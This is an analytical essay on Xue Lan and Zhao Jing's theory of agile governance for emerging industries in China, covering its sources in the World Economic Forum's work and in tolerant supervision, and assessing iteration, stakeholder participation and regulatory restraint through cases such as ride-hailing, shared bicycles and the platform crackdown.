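# Xue Lan's theory of agile governance for emerging technologies: origins and argument

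## Where the idea came from

Agile governance (敏捷治理) is a theory of how a state should regulate industries that change faster than its rules do. Under it, regulators quickly issue partial rules, which they write with the people and firms affected and revise as they learn. The theory's main statement is a 2019 paper in the journal *Chinese Public Administration* by Xue Lan and Zhao Jing, scholars of public administration at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Many of the ideas are older than the paper, and many come from outside China.

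The theory responds to the pacing problem, which is that governments make rules more slowly than technology changes. The case of Chen Chao, a driver in the city of Jinan, is an example. Chen found passengers through a ride-hailing app, and the city's passenger transport office fined him 20,000 yuan and confiscated his earnings for running a taxi service without a licence. Liu Quan (2022) recounts his appeal in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a law-journal article on supervising the digital economy. The judges agreed that Chen had broken the licensing rule but cancelled the penalty. They reasoned that when something new meets a social need and encourages innovation, a court should weigh the public's sense of the harm as well as existing law.

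Regulators have a harder job than judges because they must decide before anyone knows how the business will turn out. Liu argues that extending the old rule to cover the new service may prevent something useful from developing. But if an agency leaves the service alone and a serious failure follows, its officials may take the blame for lax enforcement.

Xue's fields are innovation policy, crisis management and public administration. According to his official Tsinghua University biography, *薛澜*, he earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, helped to lead Tsinghua's school of public policy and management from 2000 to 2018, later as dean, and serves as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. So he writes about Chinese regulation partly as an adviser to the government responsible for it.

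Before Xue began using the word "agile", he had studied how government should guide China's "strategic emerging industries", the young sectors that state planners had singled out for support. Wei Jieyu, Xue and Zhou Yuan (2016) wrote *战略性新兴产业政府引导方式创新研究* as part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. They found that these industries had grown well over the previous five years but lacked core technologies, that resources were scattered, and that institutions and supporting facilities lagged behind. They recommended replacing the old model, in which government led, with one in which the market leads and government guides, and giving government new governance tools for steering an industry.

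Both of those ideas reappear in the later theory. The abstract of the 2016 paper does not include the pacing problem or any discussion of danger to the public. Wei and colleagues wanted industries to grow, which is a different task from deciding what to do about Chen Chao. Xue may have drawn the missing part from crisis management, which deals with officials who must act before they know enough, but this is a guess based on his list of fields.

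### The World Economic Forum's white paper

The name "agile governance" came from the World Economic Forum, which brings business and government leaders together at Davos. The Forum calls the current merging of digital, biological and physical technologies the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and Xue was using that term too by June 2018. Tsinghua University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Is Coming* records a public lecture he gave under that title to more than 1,000 people.

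The Forum had begun a programme on agile governance that January. Elmi and Davis announced it in *How governance is changing in the 4IR* and described its aim as shortening the time lag that forces policymakers to react to new technologies instead of anticipating them. They were fairer to governments than most writing of this kind. They pointed out that new technologies are hard for any organisation to handle, and that a state, unlike any company, has to protect and serve a whole population through hundreds of agencies.

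The central document is the World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018), a white paper that the Forum's website dates to 24 April 2018, although Elmi and Davis were already citing it with a January date. It argues that the institutions that traditionally shaped the social effects of technology, including companies and civil society organisations as well as governments, are struggling to keep up. The white paper defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", and adds that making policy is no longer a job for governments alone. This last point is the most important, because a ministry could be adaptive and human-centred without involving anyone outside government.

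The white paper drew on systems thinking, which examines how the parts of a problem affect one another, and design thinking, in which policymakers build early prototypes of a policy and learn from how people respond, according to URENIO's *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), a summary published the same month. The practical tools include policy labs, which are small government units that try out new ways of making policy, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. LATR Lab's *Agile Governance* also lists crowdsourced policymaking, data sharing between public bodies and firms, industry self-regulation, and ethical principles drawn up by technology leaders.

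These tools differ greatly in how much authority the state keeps. The regulator decides who enters a sandbox and what happens afterwards, whereas firms write the rules under self-regulation. In *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?*, Broekaert and Espinel (2018) covered much of that range. They praised Rwanda for regulating drones by their mission as well as their physical specifications, and the United States for issuing voluntary best practices on cybersecurity where the differing needs of industries had blocked binding rules. They also imagined governments as "super-regulators" that license private standard-setting bodies and judge them by results.

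Victoria Espinel, one of the two, runs BSA, the software industry's trade association. A representative of firms facing regulation thus helped to introduce the idea, which is relevant because so many of the tools hand work to firms, though it does not refute anything. In a March 2019 article, the World Economic Forum (2019) complained that officials were reducing the tools to mere methods, as if "agile governance means fast and cheap" and a sandbox had no rules.

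### From software to a lecture in Shanghai

Broekaert and Espinel write that agility "stems from the field of software development". In agile development, programmers deliver a small working piece, show it to the people who will use it, and decide what to build next based on the response. They do this instead of writing a complete specification and then spending a year building to it. A group of practitioners set out the approach in a manifesto in 2001.

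The route from there into governance ran through a Forum council on software and society, which Espinel chaired. In 2015 the council published a call for agile governance principles modelled on the manifesto. Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie, in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, a later account by Forum staff, reproduce its four values:

- outcomes over rules
- responding to change over following a plan
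- participation over control
- self-organization over centralization

The line about change is word for word from the software manifesto. The council described agile methods as "readily adaptable to governance", but nothing in the passage that Mergenthaler and colleagues quote supports this large claim. Software is unusually easy to revise. A developer can withdraw a bad release the same afternoon, but a firm that has bought vehicles or hired staff to comply with a rule cannot undo that as easily when the rule changes.

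Xue took up the Forum's definition, as shown by a lecture he gave at Tongji University in Shanghai on 18 October 2019, a couple of months after the paper with Zhao. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Agile Governance* (2021), the university's English write-up, reports that he described agile governance as an "adaptive, people-oriented, inclusive and sustainable policy-making model". These are the Forum's adjectives in the same order, except for "people-oriented", which means the same as the Forum's "human-centred". The write-up does not credit the Forum.

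The second sentence of the white paper's definition describes agile governance as able to make "actual or perceived contributions to public value". Shorter versions of the definition leave this sentence out, but Mergenthaler and colleagues quote it in full. "Perceived" is an odd word to use when justifying a way of governing. The sentence closely resembles how Conboy (2009) had defined the agility of a software development method in *Agility from First Principles*.

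| Element | Conboy, on software methods | White paper, as quoted by Mergenthaler and colleagues | Xue's lecture, as reported by Tongji University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | "continual readiness" | "continual readiness" | absent |
| Speed | "rapidly or inherently create change" | "rapidly navigate change" | "harness changes" |
| Timing | "proactively or reactively embrace change" | "proactively or reactively embrace change" | absent |
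| Learning | "learn from change" | "learn from change" | "learn from them" |
| Value | "perceived customer value" | "actual or perceived end-user value" | "actual or perceived contributions to public value" |

This wording is the only evidence that the Forum drew on Conboy, directly or indirectly, and it may have come through an intermediate text. Still, five matching elements in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence.

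Conboy assembled his definition of agility from research on manufacturing and management. He started with flexibility, the ability to create or embrace change. Writers on agility considered speed as important as flexibility, so he added "rapidly." They treated change as never-ending, so he replaced "ability" with "continual readiness." They also stressed learning, so he added that. The part about value came from lean manufacturing, the tradition of cutting waste that developed at Toyota. Lean researchers had concluded that the customer, not the producer, decides what counts as waste, so the definition refers to value as the customer perceives it.

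The definition makes sense for software, because someone has usually ordered the product and can judge whether it was worth having. No one is in that position for "public value". Chen Chao, his passengers and Jinan's licensed taxi drivers would presumably have valued his fine quite differently, and the definition does not specify whose perception counts. Taken literally, it also covers a policy that only looks beneficial. It would be unfair to conclude much from one phrase in a university's report of a lecture, but the phrase does show that the software definition was applied to the state without being adapted.

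Conboy also gives reason to doubt the council's confidence. He found that hardly any two texts on agile methods shared a definition. Some critics thought the commercial methods suited mainly small teams in one place, working on systems where failure is not critical, though others disputed that limit. If the limit is real, the methods may be a poor model for regulating finance or transport.

The rest of the lecture is much more Xue's own. He said that China was a latecomer to the first three industrial revolutions and could soften the harms of new technology by studying countries that had faced them first. In the fourth, it leads in some fields, and he concluded that it had taken on the responsibilities of a major country. It also has less foreign experience to learn from in those fields, which adds a specifically Chinese difficulty to the pacing problem.

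He then proposed that China give up its one-sided pursuit of "efficiency", have many actors govern together, make full use of big data, use weak interventions to get strong policy effects, and build a government that innovates and learns. His view of efficiency differed from that of the Forum's council, which had recommended agile methods because they meet users' goals "efficiently".

No available source says that Xue helped write the World Economic Forum's version of agile governance. The Forum's profile, *Xue Lan*, lists his posts, and none of them concerns its agile governance work. His name is also missing from the articles collected under the Forum's *Global Future Council on the Future of Technology Policy*, though this is weaker evidence because council members need not write articles. He does appear at Forum events. Sinica's *Agile Governance*, a 2026 podcast interview recorded at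 the Forum's meeting in Dalian, introduces him as one of the architects of "China's concept" of agile governance, and that wording seems about right.

### Tolerant supervision, the domestic source

By the time the Forum published its white paper, the Chinese government had its own doctrine for new kinds of business, officially called inclusive and prudent supervision (包容审慎监管), or tolerant supervision for short. Under this doctrine, the state gives a new business time and room for error while enforcing safety limits.

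Liu traces the doctrine to a State Council work plan of May 2016. Under the plan, officials were to monitor and analyse internet and sharing-economy businesses whose direction was still unclear, and tolerate their growth in the meantime. They were to supervise strictly where the potential risk was large. The full phrase appeared in January 2017, in a document from the State Council's General Office. That June, Premier Li Keqiang used it at the Forum's summer meeting in China, crediting the approach with the rapid and healthy growth of e-commerce, mobile payment and shared bicycles. The Forum's hosts heard the Chinese doctrine some months before they launched their programme, but nothing suggests that they drew on it.

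Li gave the reasoning at a press conference on 15 March 2019, five months before Xue and Zhao's paper. Ma (2019) reported it in *China to adopt prudent regulations on new business models*. Li said that far more is always unknown than known about new things, so the government would not regulate new business models arbitrarily and would give them a chance to grow, with a clear bottom line on public safety. On this reasoning, the regulator holds back because it does not yet know what it would be regulating, whether or not it approves of the business.

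The doctrine became law after the paper appeared. Article 55 of the Regulation on Optimizing the Business Environment, in force since 1 January 2020, requires governments at every level to apply inclusive and prudent supervision to new technologies, industries, business forms and business models. Governments must write rules suited to the nature of each kind of activity and leave enough room for development. Liu notes that nobody has an objective measure of "enough".

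### Borrowed, inherited and new

The dates and wording show where most parts of the theory came from. Xue took the name, the setting in a Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the definition from the Forum. The emphasis on multi-stakeholder participation, in which government, firms, experts and the public share rule-making, probably came from there too. Of these elements, participation had the least support in Chinese policy. In the passages Liu quotes from the 2016 plan and Article 55, the state decides how long to wait and when to step in, and those it regulates have no part in the decision. Liu proposes open decision procedures as a repair to the doctrine, which suggests that the doctrine did not originally include them.

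Chinese policy already included patience towards new businesses and the safety line. By 2016, Xue had also written in favour of letting the market lead and the government guide. The origin of learning by trial is less clear. The Forum took it from software, but Chinese reformers had long run local pilots before making national changes, under the slogan of crossing the river by feeling for the stones, so a Chinese official who met the idea in 2019 would hardly have needed to know its software origins to understand it.

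Three of Xue's points appear in neither the Forum's definition nor the State Council texts: the argument based on China's loss of its latecomer position, the warning against pursuing efficiency for its own sake, and the claim that weak interventions can have strong effects. The last is the boldest. Under tolerant supervision, officials hold back for now and are strict where the danger is great, whereas Xue proposed that a well-chosen light intervention could achieve much of what a heavy one does. The Tongji University report states this claim in a single clause and doesn't explain how it would work.

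## What the 2019 paper by Xue Lan and Zhao Jing argues

Two months before the Shanghai lecture, Xue and Zhao had made a more systematic case in *走向敏捷治理* ("Toward Agile Governance"), a seven-page paper on how emerging industries develop and how a state should regulate them. An emerging industry (新兴产业) is a young one whose technology, risks, profits and market are still highly uncertain. The paper's abstract only outlines the argument, so readers must infer some of the reasoning between its steps.

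### Aims and timing

Xue and Zhao start from the premise that nobody can predict what path an emerging industry will take, what risks and returns it will bring, or whether the market will have confidence in it. They conclude that regulators cannot settle what to aim for or when to act.

If the path is unclear, a rule written for today's business may not fit what the business becomes. If the risks and returns are unclear, nobody can say whether the harm a strict rule would prevent outweighs the benefit it would destroy. Confidence is a slightly different problem because the regulator influences it. A hint of a ban can scare off investors and an official licence can attract them, so even a regulator who waits to see whether an industry is viable affects its viability.

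*Regulation of Emerging Risks*, an American law-review article, describes another problem with waiting. US agencies need a good deal of information to justify a rule, so they put off making one while a technology's effects are uncertain. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political influence, and by the time an agency knows enough to act, the industry is strong enough to resist. The article's examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. If this is right, a regulator has no neutral moment to step in, which supports Xue and Zhao's claim about timing.

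Their claim about aims is harder to assess. Jiang Daxing and Wang Shoujie, two legal scholars at Peking University, found in *共享经济的法律规制* that some Chinese local governments had banned the sharing of cars and homes, some had expressly allowed it, and others had taken no clear position. Jiang and Wang attribute the split to different ideas about what regulation is for. But it may also reflect local interests, such as how much a city depended on its taxi companies, and a city government that is protecting its taxi companies has a clear aim.

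Shi (2017), in *Regulation of Integrated Emerging Industries*, argues that new industries do not need a theory of their own. Writing for the Development Research Center, a think tank under the State Council, he saw no fundamental theoretical difference between regulating older industries and regulating businesses that combine the internet with a traditional trade. Network effects, for example, are a reason to regulate telephone companies as well as ride-hailing platforms. Shi thought the differences were more practical, in that the new businesses gain more from scale, their platforms perform a partly public function, and regulation divided by territory does not suit them.

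Shi's point weakens the premise without refuting it. A regulator can know from the start that passengers should be safe and that no platform should abuse a monopoly. But it cannot know then how much of each danger a particular business will create, or which rule would reduce that danger without unacceptable drawbacks. Xue and Zhao's claim is more convincing if "aims" means specific targets rather than general goals such as safety.

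In a later paper on algorithms, *应对不确定性挑战*, Jia Kai, Zhao Jing and Fu Hongyu (2023) describe the uncertainty more precisely, listing "common ignorance" and vague goals among the difficulties. Common ignorance is worse than the usual problem of firms knowing more than their regulator, because a regulator can close that gap by making firms disclose what they know, but disclosure is little help when the firms don't know either.

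### Evidence from German firms

Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo tested something close to this premise in *The Impact of Standards and Regulation on Innovation in Uncertain Markets* (2017). They used the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, in which firms report on their own innovation, to study how regulation and formal standards relate to innovation efficiency (roughly, what a firm gets for the money it spends on innovating) and whether that relationship depends on market uncertainty.

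In markets with low uncertainty, formal standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. In highly uncertain markets, the pattern was reversed.

Blind and his colleagues based their expectations on the ideas that rule-makers know less than firms and that firms can shape rules to their own advantage. In an uncertain market, the lack of knowledge is probably the bigger problem. This favours formal standards, which are written by committees that include industry experts. In a settled market, established firms know what they want and may use these committees to keep rivals out.

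The result supports Xue and Zhao on one important point, that a tool suited to a mature industry can do badly in a young one. It doesn't justify leaving young industries alone, since standards are rules too. The outcome measured is how efficiently firms innovate, so the result doesn't show effects on injuries, fraud or other harm to the public. Survey data of this kind also allow other explanations, such as differences between the sorts of firm that work in uncertain markets.

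### What regulators must rethink

Xue and Zhao name three matters that regulators of emerging industries must think through again: legal assumptions, risk assessment and the balancing of interests.

Laws usually assume that a business takes a certain form. In *互联网分享经济对行政法规制的挑战与应对*, Zhang Xiaoyu, a scholar of administrative law, shows how sharing services conflict with three such assumptions, about what people may use a property for, who may enter a market, and what qualifications a worker needs. A family that lets its spare room to travellers can conflict with the first, and a driver like Chen Chao with the other two. As a result, a great deal of activity is technically illegal, and the number of people involved makes this a serious practical problem. Zhang cites an estimate that about 50 million people provided sharing services in China in 2015.

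A Tsinghua teaching case, *互联网+约租车模式的“合法化”之路*, recounts how Shanghai, like other cities, first treated ride-hailing as illegal. On 8 October 2015 it gave Didi Kuaidi the country's first licence for a ride-hailing platform. The older taxi rules had not provided for companies that match drivers with passengers.

To assess risk, an agency normally uses past records to estimate how often something goes wrong and how much harm follows. A new business has too short a history for either estimate. The agency can use figures from a similar older business, but this works only if the new one fails in the same ways.

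Some of the people affected can make themselves heard more easily than others. Taxi drivers can organise, and Zhang notes that workers in traditional trades had held collective protests against sharing services. Passengers are scattered, and firms that a strict rule would prevent from starting cannot complain. Zhang adds that regulators have interests of their own, and wants to reorganise the agencies so that they gain when the new economy does well. This might correct excessive caution, but it would also give officials a reason to overlook harm.

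### Shared bicycles as an illustration

Dockless shared bicycles, which riders unlock with a phone and leave wherever the trip ends, show how the three matters fit together. Wang (2018), in *The Dilemma and Governance Path of the Emerging Internet Industry*, treats them as typical of China's new internet businesses.

One legal assumption is that a customer who hires an object leaves a deposit against it and gets the deposit back when the object is returned. A bike-sharing company took a deposit from every user, though many users shared each bicycle. If ten people share a bicycle and each has paid 200 yuan, the company holds 2,000 yuan against it, quite possibly more than the bicycle cost. The company has partly become a business that holds the public's money, and a law about hiring things out is poorly suited to that.

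The same deposits show how risk assessment can go wrong. An official who relied on figures from ordinary cycling would have worried about collisions. Blocked pavements would have been harder to foresee, because parked bicycles became a nuisance only when there were a few hundred thousand of them. The financial risk was even harder to foresee. About eighteen months after Premier Li praised shared bicycles, Ofo, one of the two largest companies, was struggling to refund the deposits of millions of users.

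Each remedy also favours someone. A cap on the number of bicycles helps pedestrians, but it also protects existing companies from newcomers. Banning deposits protects users but hurts small companies without rich investors. Requiring companies to keep deposits in a separate account looks better than either, since it protects the money without restricting who may compete. But it would have upset any company counting on that cash to buy more bicycles.

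### Matching institutions to an industry

Xue and Zhao's central claim is that agile governance means matching an emerging industry with the institutional resources its development needs. These resources presumably include a suitable type of licence, a technical standard, a rule on who pays for accidents, or an agency with clear responsibility. Shanghai's platform licence is one example, and a separate account for deposits would be another.

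Xue and Zhao present rules as something a young industry lacks and the state supplies, whereas people usually think of rules as limits on what a firm may do. This idea is close to Xue's earlier work on strategic emerging industries, and it is more distinctive than the definition other scholars tend to take from the paper. Gu Limei and Song Yeqin (2023), in *超大城市敏捷治理的路径及其优化研究*, a study of city management in Shanghai, summarise the paper in nearly the Forum's words, which describe a way of making decisions but not their content.

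One of two difficulties with matching is that an industry's development and the public's interest can diverge. Ofo needed to use its customers' deposits to grow, even though those customers needed the money left alone. A regulator who considers only what the industry needs will get that case wrong.

The other difficulty comes from the paper's own premise. A regulator has to know an industry's needs to match institutions to them, but Xue and Zhao argue that nobody can predict the industry's path. Matching therefore makes sense only if it is provisional, so that the regulator starts with modest rules, sees what happens and adjusts them. This makes the theory depend heavily on how well regulators revise their rules.

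### Principles, relationships and tools

Xue and Zhao argue that agile governance differs from traditional regulation in its principles, relationships and tools. Its principles favor rules that can adapt over the complete and stable rules that traditional regulation aims for. Traditional regulators give orders and check whether firms obey, while agile governance changes this relationship by involving firms and others in governing. Xue made the same point in a 2026 interview with Sinica, where he rejected the idea that regulators and companies are enemies.

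Governance tools range from guidance, talks and standards to licences, penalties and bans. Xue's claim that weak interventions can have strong effects should apply to these tools, and Liu Ruoxuan and Fan Bo tested a version of it on ride-hailing in *行政检查、行政约谈能提升平台规制的效果吗？* (2023). They compared inspections, which work by threat of punishment, with regulatory talks, in which officials call a company in and press it to change. They scored the sentiment of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and checked whether the trend shifted when officials acted.

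Talks and inspections both improved public feeling at the time, but neither had a lasting effect, and the effect of inspections was steadier. The study therefore does not show that talks, the lighter tool, work as well as inspections. Liu and Fan recommend using the two together. They measured public mood, which may have little to do with whether the cars were safer, so their study is modest evidence against the bolder reading of Xue's claim.

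None of the three headings deals directly with timing, although timing is half of the paper's premise. Xue and Zhao may have noticed this. According to Gu and Song, a 2021 paper on cities that Xue and Zhao wrote with Wu Guansheng defined agile governance by its object, pace, methods and relationships, which gives pace its own heading.

### Flexible and comprehensive

Xue and Zhao call for a regulatory framework that is both flexible and comprehensive. These aims are in tension because a comprehensive set of rules has many parts that refer to one another, so changing one means checking the rest. Flexible rules are easier to change, but firms find them harder to predict. Liu Quan makes a similar complaint about tolerant supervision.

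The best way to reconcile them is probably to apply the two words to different things. The framework can be comprehensive, with an agency responsible for every serious risk and a full range of tools available, while the rules stay few and easy to revise. This reading fits Xue's remark to Sinica that "you can't be comprehensive", which was about the rules. A later paper on AI, *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, takes this approach by pairing types of risk with sets of tools.

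Shanghai's city management system, which Gu and Song studied, has a similar design. By the end of 2022 it covered the whole city, with operations centres in all 16 districts and in 215 subdistricts and towns. Departments handle ordinary problems in their own way, and the operations centres take charge in an emergency.

Gu and Song admire the system but found that its parts did not always work together. Data moved easily to higher levels but was hard to get back down. When a problem involved several departments, unclear duties encouraged them to pass it to one another. Regulating an industry is different from running a city's services, but an industry like ride-hailing also falls under several agencies. A full set of tools is of little use if each agency expects another to act.

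## How iteration, participation and tolerant supervision are meant to work

In an interview that Sinica released on 25 June 2026, the host, Kaiser Kuo, asked Xue how agile governance differs from light-touch regulation or deregulation. Xue replied that he still wanted to achieve the function of governance, but without the traditional official approach. He admitted that "agile" and "governance" make a "weird combination", because people expect governance to be formal and slow.

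Xue told Sinica that regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, write rules that leave no gaps, and put the draft through experts, stakeholders and due process. A technology like AI, he said, has changed by the time they finish.

Xue's alternative combines a changed mindset, partnership with companies instead of a "cat and mouse game", and light-touch tools. These match the principles, relationships and tools of the 2019 paper, except that the paper's tools range from light-touch to heavier ones.

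### Iteration

Iteration means issuing a limited rule early, watching its effects and revising it. A city might begin with a short rule for ride-hailing that requires insurance, driver checks and a monthly accident report. After six months it would know whether drivers were working dangerously long hours, and it could add a limit on hours or leave the rule unchanged. Even a flawed early rule does some good, because the reporting requirement gives officials information they would not get by waiting.

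This works only if the effects show up quickly and officials can undo their mistakes. Facial recognition met neither condition very well. Liu Quan recounts that Chinese companies and agencies used it widely for years before any rules were written for it. The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation on it in July 2021, and a law protecting personal information followed in August. These rules could protect people from then on, but they could not undo the earlier collection of a great many people's facial data, and people cannot change their faces as they would a password.

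*Closing the gap*, a UK government report on regulation and innovation, warns that acting early is also risky, because an early rule may needlessly shut out a new technology. It recommends rules that officials can adapt, with a review after they take effect, which is close to what Xue wants.

The most serious objection is that firms cannot plan if the rules keep changing. A company that builds its service around this year's rule may have to rebuild it next year, and a cautious investor may decide not to invest.

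China's crackdown on its internet platforms shows how bad this can get. Angela Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022), in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, dates its start to October 2020. The authorities made Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, cancel the world's largest stock market listing 48 hours before trading was due to begin. The antitrust authority then investigated Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan and fined them a record total of $3.3 billion. In July 2021 the cyberspace regulator began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. Within a few months, China had gone from lax regulation of its platforms to some of the most forceful in the world.

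Zhang attributes the swing mainly to a lack of information among China's top leaders, who are powerful generalists and leave the details to specialised agencies. While the leaders were promoting innovation, the agencies avoided any action that might slow growth and passed little bad news upwards. Companies lobbied the leadership directly and played the agencies off against one another, and censorship muted public complaints. By the time the leaders learned of problems, they had become crises. The leaders then mobilised every agency at once, with little restraint from the courts.

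Sinica's programme notes include the question "failure of the model, or agility of a different kind?" If "the model" means iteration, Zhang's evidence makes me reluctant to call it either. Regulators held back for years and then reversed course, instead of issuing small rules and correcting them. One huge, late correction does not refute a theory that recommends small, early ones.

That defence is limited, because the same agencies would have to keep revising the rules. Zhang attributes their silence to the hierarchy they work in, which a better theory of regulation would not change. *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, the later paper on AI, acknowledges that bureaucratic regulators are naturally bad at handling uncertainty. A government that can revise a rule quickly, with little interference from judges, can also reverse it abruptly.

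Zhang finds that the crackdown strengthened financial, antitrust and data regulation and seems to have restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation. But she also thinks the swing in policy created risks, including to financial stability.

Some of it was predictable. An article in Fortune (2021) points out that the 14th Five-Year Plan had named the sectors the state meant to regulate or restrain, among them platforms and after-school tutoring. But the plan gave companies limited warning at best, because it came out in the spring of 2021, months after Ant had lost its listing, and because a company could know its sector was listed without knowing what the rule would be.

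A better reply is that rules are unlikely to stay stable in a fast-changing industry. Even if officials write a complete rule, they will have to replace it when the industry outgrows it, probably in a hurry. Firms cope with changing interest rates because they know who sets them, when, and roughly on what grounds. They could tolerate changing rules too if officials set fixed review dates and gave reasons for each revision. Companies had very little of this predictability during the crackdown.

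### Participation

The case for multi-stakeholder participation starts from the fact that companies know things before regulators do. A ride-hailing platform records every trip and complaint, while the transport office hears mostly about the cases that go badly wrong. If the platform shares its records, officials can see the effects of a rule within weeks. But when the platform and the regulator are playing cat and mouse, the platform has every reason to hide those records.

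Liu also argues that because digital firms can easily conceal violations, inspectors spend a lot to catch only a few. He would move some of that effort into rewarding firms that comply, for example by reducing their other obligations. For firms that have broken a rule, he suggests settlements. The firm promises to rebuild its compliance system, and if it has done so by the end of a trial period, it gets a lighter penalty or none.

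Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, says in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Excellence in a Dynamic World* (2026) that regulators who listen to firms, and show that they have listened, build trust and can improve compliance. He adds that regulators can listen without agreeing. He also considers it essential to engage with the people the rules protect. Chinese practice looks weakest on this last point.

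In Zhang's account, companies have plenty of ways to reach the state, while the public must "yelp" to be heard. Small merchants, drivers and couriers did gain from the crackdown, because the government pressed platforms to treat them better, but those gains came from a campaign ordered from above rather than from taking part in policymaking.

Xu Lei (2026), in *实验主义治理*, an article on governing AI by experiment, finds a similar imbalance. Small firms and local research institutes cannot afford complicated trials. Members of the public often lack the expertise to take part, a channel for doing so, or a direct interest in the result. The data are therefore skewed towards the concerns of the stronger participants. Xu's example of broad cooperation is a generative AI safety laboratory in the Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau region. Official bodies lead it, and its listed partners are government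 departments, companies, universities, research institutes and media organisations, with no group that represents users.

In practice, the participants are mostly large companies and experts, so there is a real danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Xu warns that companies may hide risks to release a product sooner, or select and doctor the data they hand over. Liu thinks regulatory sandboxes are especially prone to capture because they depend on close cooperation, and he wants independent third parties to judge the results.

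Independent evaluation and a stronger public voice would both help, but they take time. Xue listed stakeholder review among the stages that make ordinary rule-making too slow for AI. He presumably has in mind continuous contact instead of a round of hearings before each rule. But continuous contact suits companies that employ people to deal with government. A courier or a tenant is more likely to manage one hearing than a standing relationship with a ministry. Under the theory, participation must be quick to shorten the lag and broad to prevent capture, and I don't see how Xue can fully achieve both.

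### Tolerant supervision

In Xue and Zhao's theory, as in official policy, a regulator should hold back at first. Early restraint gives time to see which feared dangers are real. Liu cites the messaging app WeChat as a success. In its early days people worried about what users would say on it, about mobile payments and about the small traders who sold through it. The government decided to "take a look" before regulating, and a large industry grew up around the app.

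Some local governments have turned this into a fixed observation period. Jilin province's market regulator and the Laoshan district of Qingdao both give certain new businesses one to two years. Liu thinks regulators should step in sooner if they come to understand the business or if it crosses a safety line.

Regulators can learn from waiting only if a danger appears on a small scale before it appears on a large one. With businesses that hold other people's money, as Ofo did, there is often no such early sign. China's first peer-to-peer lending platform, Paipaidai, opened in 2007, and regulators left the sector largely alone. The sector grew wildly until 2018, when many platforms failed and investors lost heavily.

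The market for long-term rental flats followed the same pattern. *新兴业态包容性监管的生态变迁与体系创新*, a study of Nanjing, traces it from official support, through the collapse of operators such as Danke, to the rebuilding of the rules. Danke leased flats from owners and sublet them to tenants, many of them young. It often collected a year's rent in advance, through a loan in the tenant's name, and paid the owner in smaller instalments. While the company was growing, it could use new tenants' money to pay what it owed on older flats.

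The study found that tolerance helped the market grow, which it counts as a benefit partly because young people in big cities struggle to find housing. But when a major external shock came, regulators had not updated their methods and the agencies involved did not work together well enough. The study still favours tolerance and recommends building a better system around it. That seems too kind to the policy, because growth was hiding the danger and a longer or friendlier wait would not have revealed it. Nanjing needed an early rule about prepaid rent, which supports iteration rather than waiting.

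Officials who fear blame can also be too strict, and Liu gives two examples. In 2017 China banned initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens, while Germany, the United States and Singapore sorted the tokens by type and regulated them accordingly. National ride-hailing rules in 2016 required licences for the platform, the driver and the car, and some cities then added conditions on drivers' household registration and education. Many cars continued to operate illegally.

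Liu argues that tolerant supervision gives officials enormous discretion over whether, when and how to act. He proposes four ways to constrain that discretion without abolishing it.

- **Open procedure.** Officials should hold hearings and publish an analysis of what a proposed rule would do. They would settle the aim, pick measures that really serve it, choose the least burdensome of those that work equally well, and check that the harm is in proportion to the benefit. Outsiders could challenge the result.
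- **Trials.** Firms and regulators should test products and rules on a limited scale, as in a sandbox.
- **Protection for honest error.** Officials who make a mistake in good faith while trying something new should face little or no punishment, and so should firms whose violations are minor.
- **Oversight.** Higher authorities should check that rules are lawful and do not restrict competition, and courts should ask whether a regulator's decision was reasonable as well as legal.

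An open procedure would probably have helped in Nanjing, where a sceptical outsider might have asked about the prepaid rent. But cost-benefit analysis is hardest for a young industry with no track record. Liu accepts that some subjectivity will remain, so he wants the analysis to be public.

Protection for honest error is the most delicate of the four. It has supporters elsewhere, including a contributor to The Regulatory Review's essay collection *From Regulation 1.0 to 2.0*, who argues that regulators need "permission to fail". Party policy in China already separates mistakes made through inexperience from knowing violations, and well-meant errors from those made for private gain. But an official who ignored a risk as a favour to a company will also say he was being tolerant. Liu admits that the legal provision is abstract and needs detailed procedures to prevent abuse.

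Several places have put the protection for firms in writing. Shanxi province published a list of 81 matters in which market regulators may waive a penalty. Such lists make leniency more predictable, and I think they are the most practical part of Liu's article. But he also writes that under tolerant supervision, regulators need not always enforce rules strictly or pursue every violation. Without strong courts, that would give any agency very wide discretion. Liu himself warns of selective enforcement and of enforcement by campaign, which the platform crackdown looked much like.

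### Deregulation and experimentalist governance

Agile governance differs from deregulation, though its tolerance makes the two easy to confuse. Supporters of deregulation want to remove rules they think do more harm than good, and would be content never to replace them. Xue wants rules introduced earlier than they are now. Official policy on tolerant supervision also requires oversight. In a 2019 document, the State Council told agencies to set an observation period for businesses they don't yet understand, and forbade them to ban such businesses outright or let them run unchecked.

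From outside, though, an agency that is observing looks much like one that is doing nothing. They differ in whether someone is collecting information and has the authority to act on it. By that standard, the supervision of peer-to-peer lending in its early years looks close to deregulation, regardless of what officials called it.

Agile governance is harder to distinguish from experimentalist governance. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, the scholars most associated with experimentalist governance, developed it largely from European Union practice. Xu summarises their version as a cycle. A central body sets broad goals and measures of progress, local bodies pursue the goals in their own ways, everyone compares results, and the central body revises the goals and methods.

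Scholars often mix agile governance with experimentalist governance. *静态到敏捷* ("From static to agile"), by Lü Yue and colleagues (2026), compares AI sandboxes in nine countries. Despite its title, it uses experimentalist governance as its framework.

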